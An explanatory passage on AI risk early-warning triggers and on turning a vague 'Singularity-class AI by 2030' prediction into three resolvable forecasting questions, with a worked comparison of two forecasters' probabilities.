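Early-warning levels are the best of the three for preventing harm, because they work even if nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. They require a cautious guess, and a very cautious guess causes false alarms. Sarma and colleagues propose that the first response to a warning be a review of existing plans, which is less disruptive than a halt if the alarm is false. Their suggested triggers include AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research, though people would first have to agree on how to measure that share.

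### Rewriting a forecast

Suppose someone predicts "Singularity-class AI by 2030". Even the date is ambiguous, since "by 2030" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. If we take the deadline to be 31 December 2030, we can replace the prediction with three questions.

1. Ability: will one AI system do at least 90 percent of a set of 500 desk jobs as well as experienced professionals using the tools of 2025? An independent evaluator chooses the jobs in 2027 and keeps them secret, and judges compare the results without knowing who produced them. Fixing the jobs matters because, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues, a claim of AGI is undefined until it specifies the tasks it covers.
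2. Acceleration: will any company's models improve for a full year at least three times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and faster still the year after? Outside evaluators publish several versions of their analysis in advance. The answer is yes if all versions agree on yes and no if all agree on no. Otherwise the question is void and nobody scores.
3. Effect: will world output in 2030, after inflation, be at least 20 percent above its highest level in any earlier year? The World Bank's figures at the end of 2031 decide. Comparing output with its earlier peak prevents a recovery from a war or pandemic from counting.

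The second question is based on Fine's rule. METR's estimates for Anthropic in 2026 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions. With a cut-off of two, the answer would have depended on which assumptions were used, but with a cut-off of three it is no under all of them.

Now imagine two forecasters who both gave the original prediction a 40 percent chance.

| Question | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
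|---|---|---|
| Ability | 70% | 45% |
| Acceleration | 40% | 40% |
| Effect | 3% | 25% |

They seemed to agree, but they expect different futures. If "Singularity-class" requires a yes to all three questions, the first forecaster can consistently give it at most 3 percent, and the second at most 25. If one yes is enough, the first has to give it at least 70 percent and the second at least 45. So the wording can determine which of them should be more confident.

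Someone who follows Vinge could fairly complain that none of the questions covers unpredictability. The remedy is to add a fourth question, perhaps on whether expert forecasts made in 2029 prove more accurate than guesses, and to agree before 2029 on how to score it.
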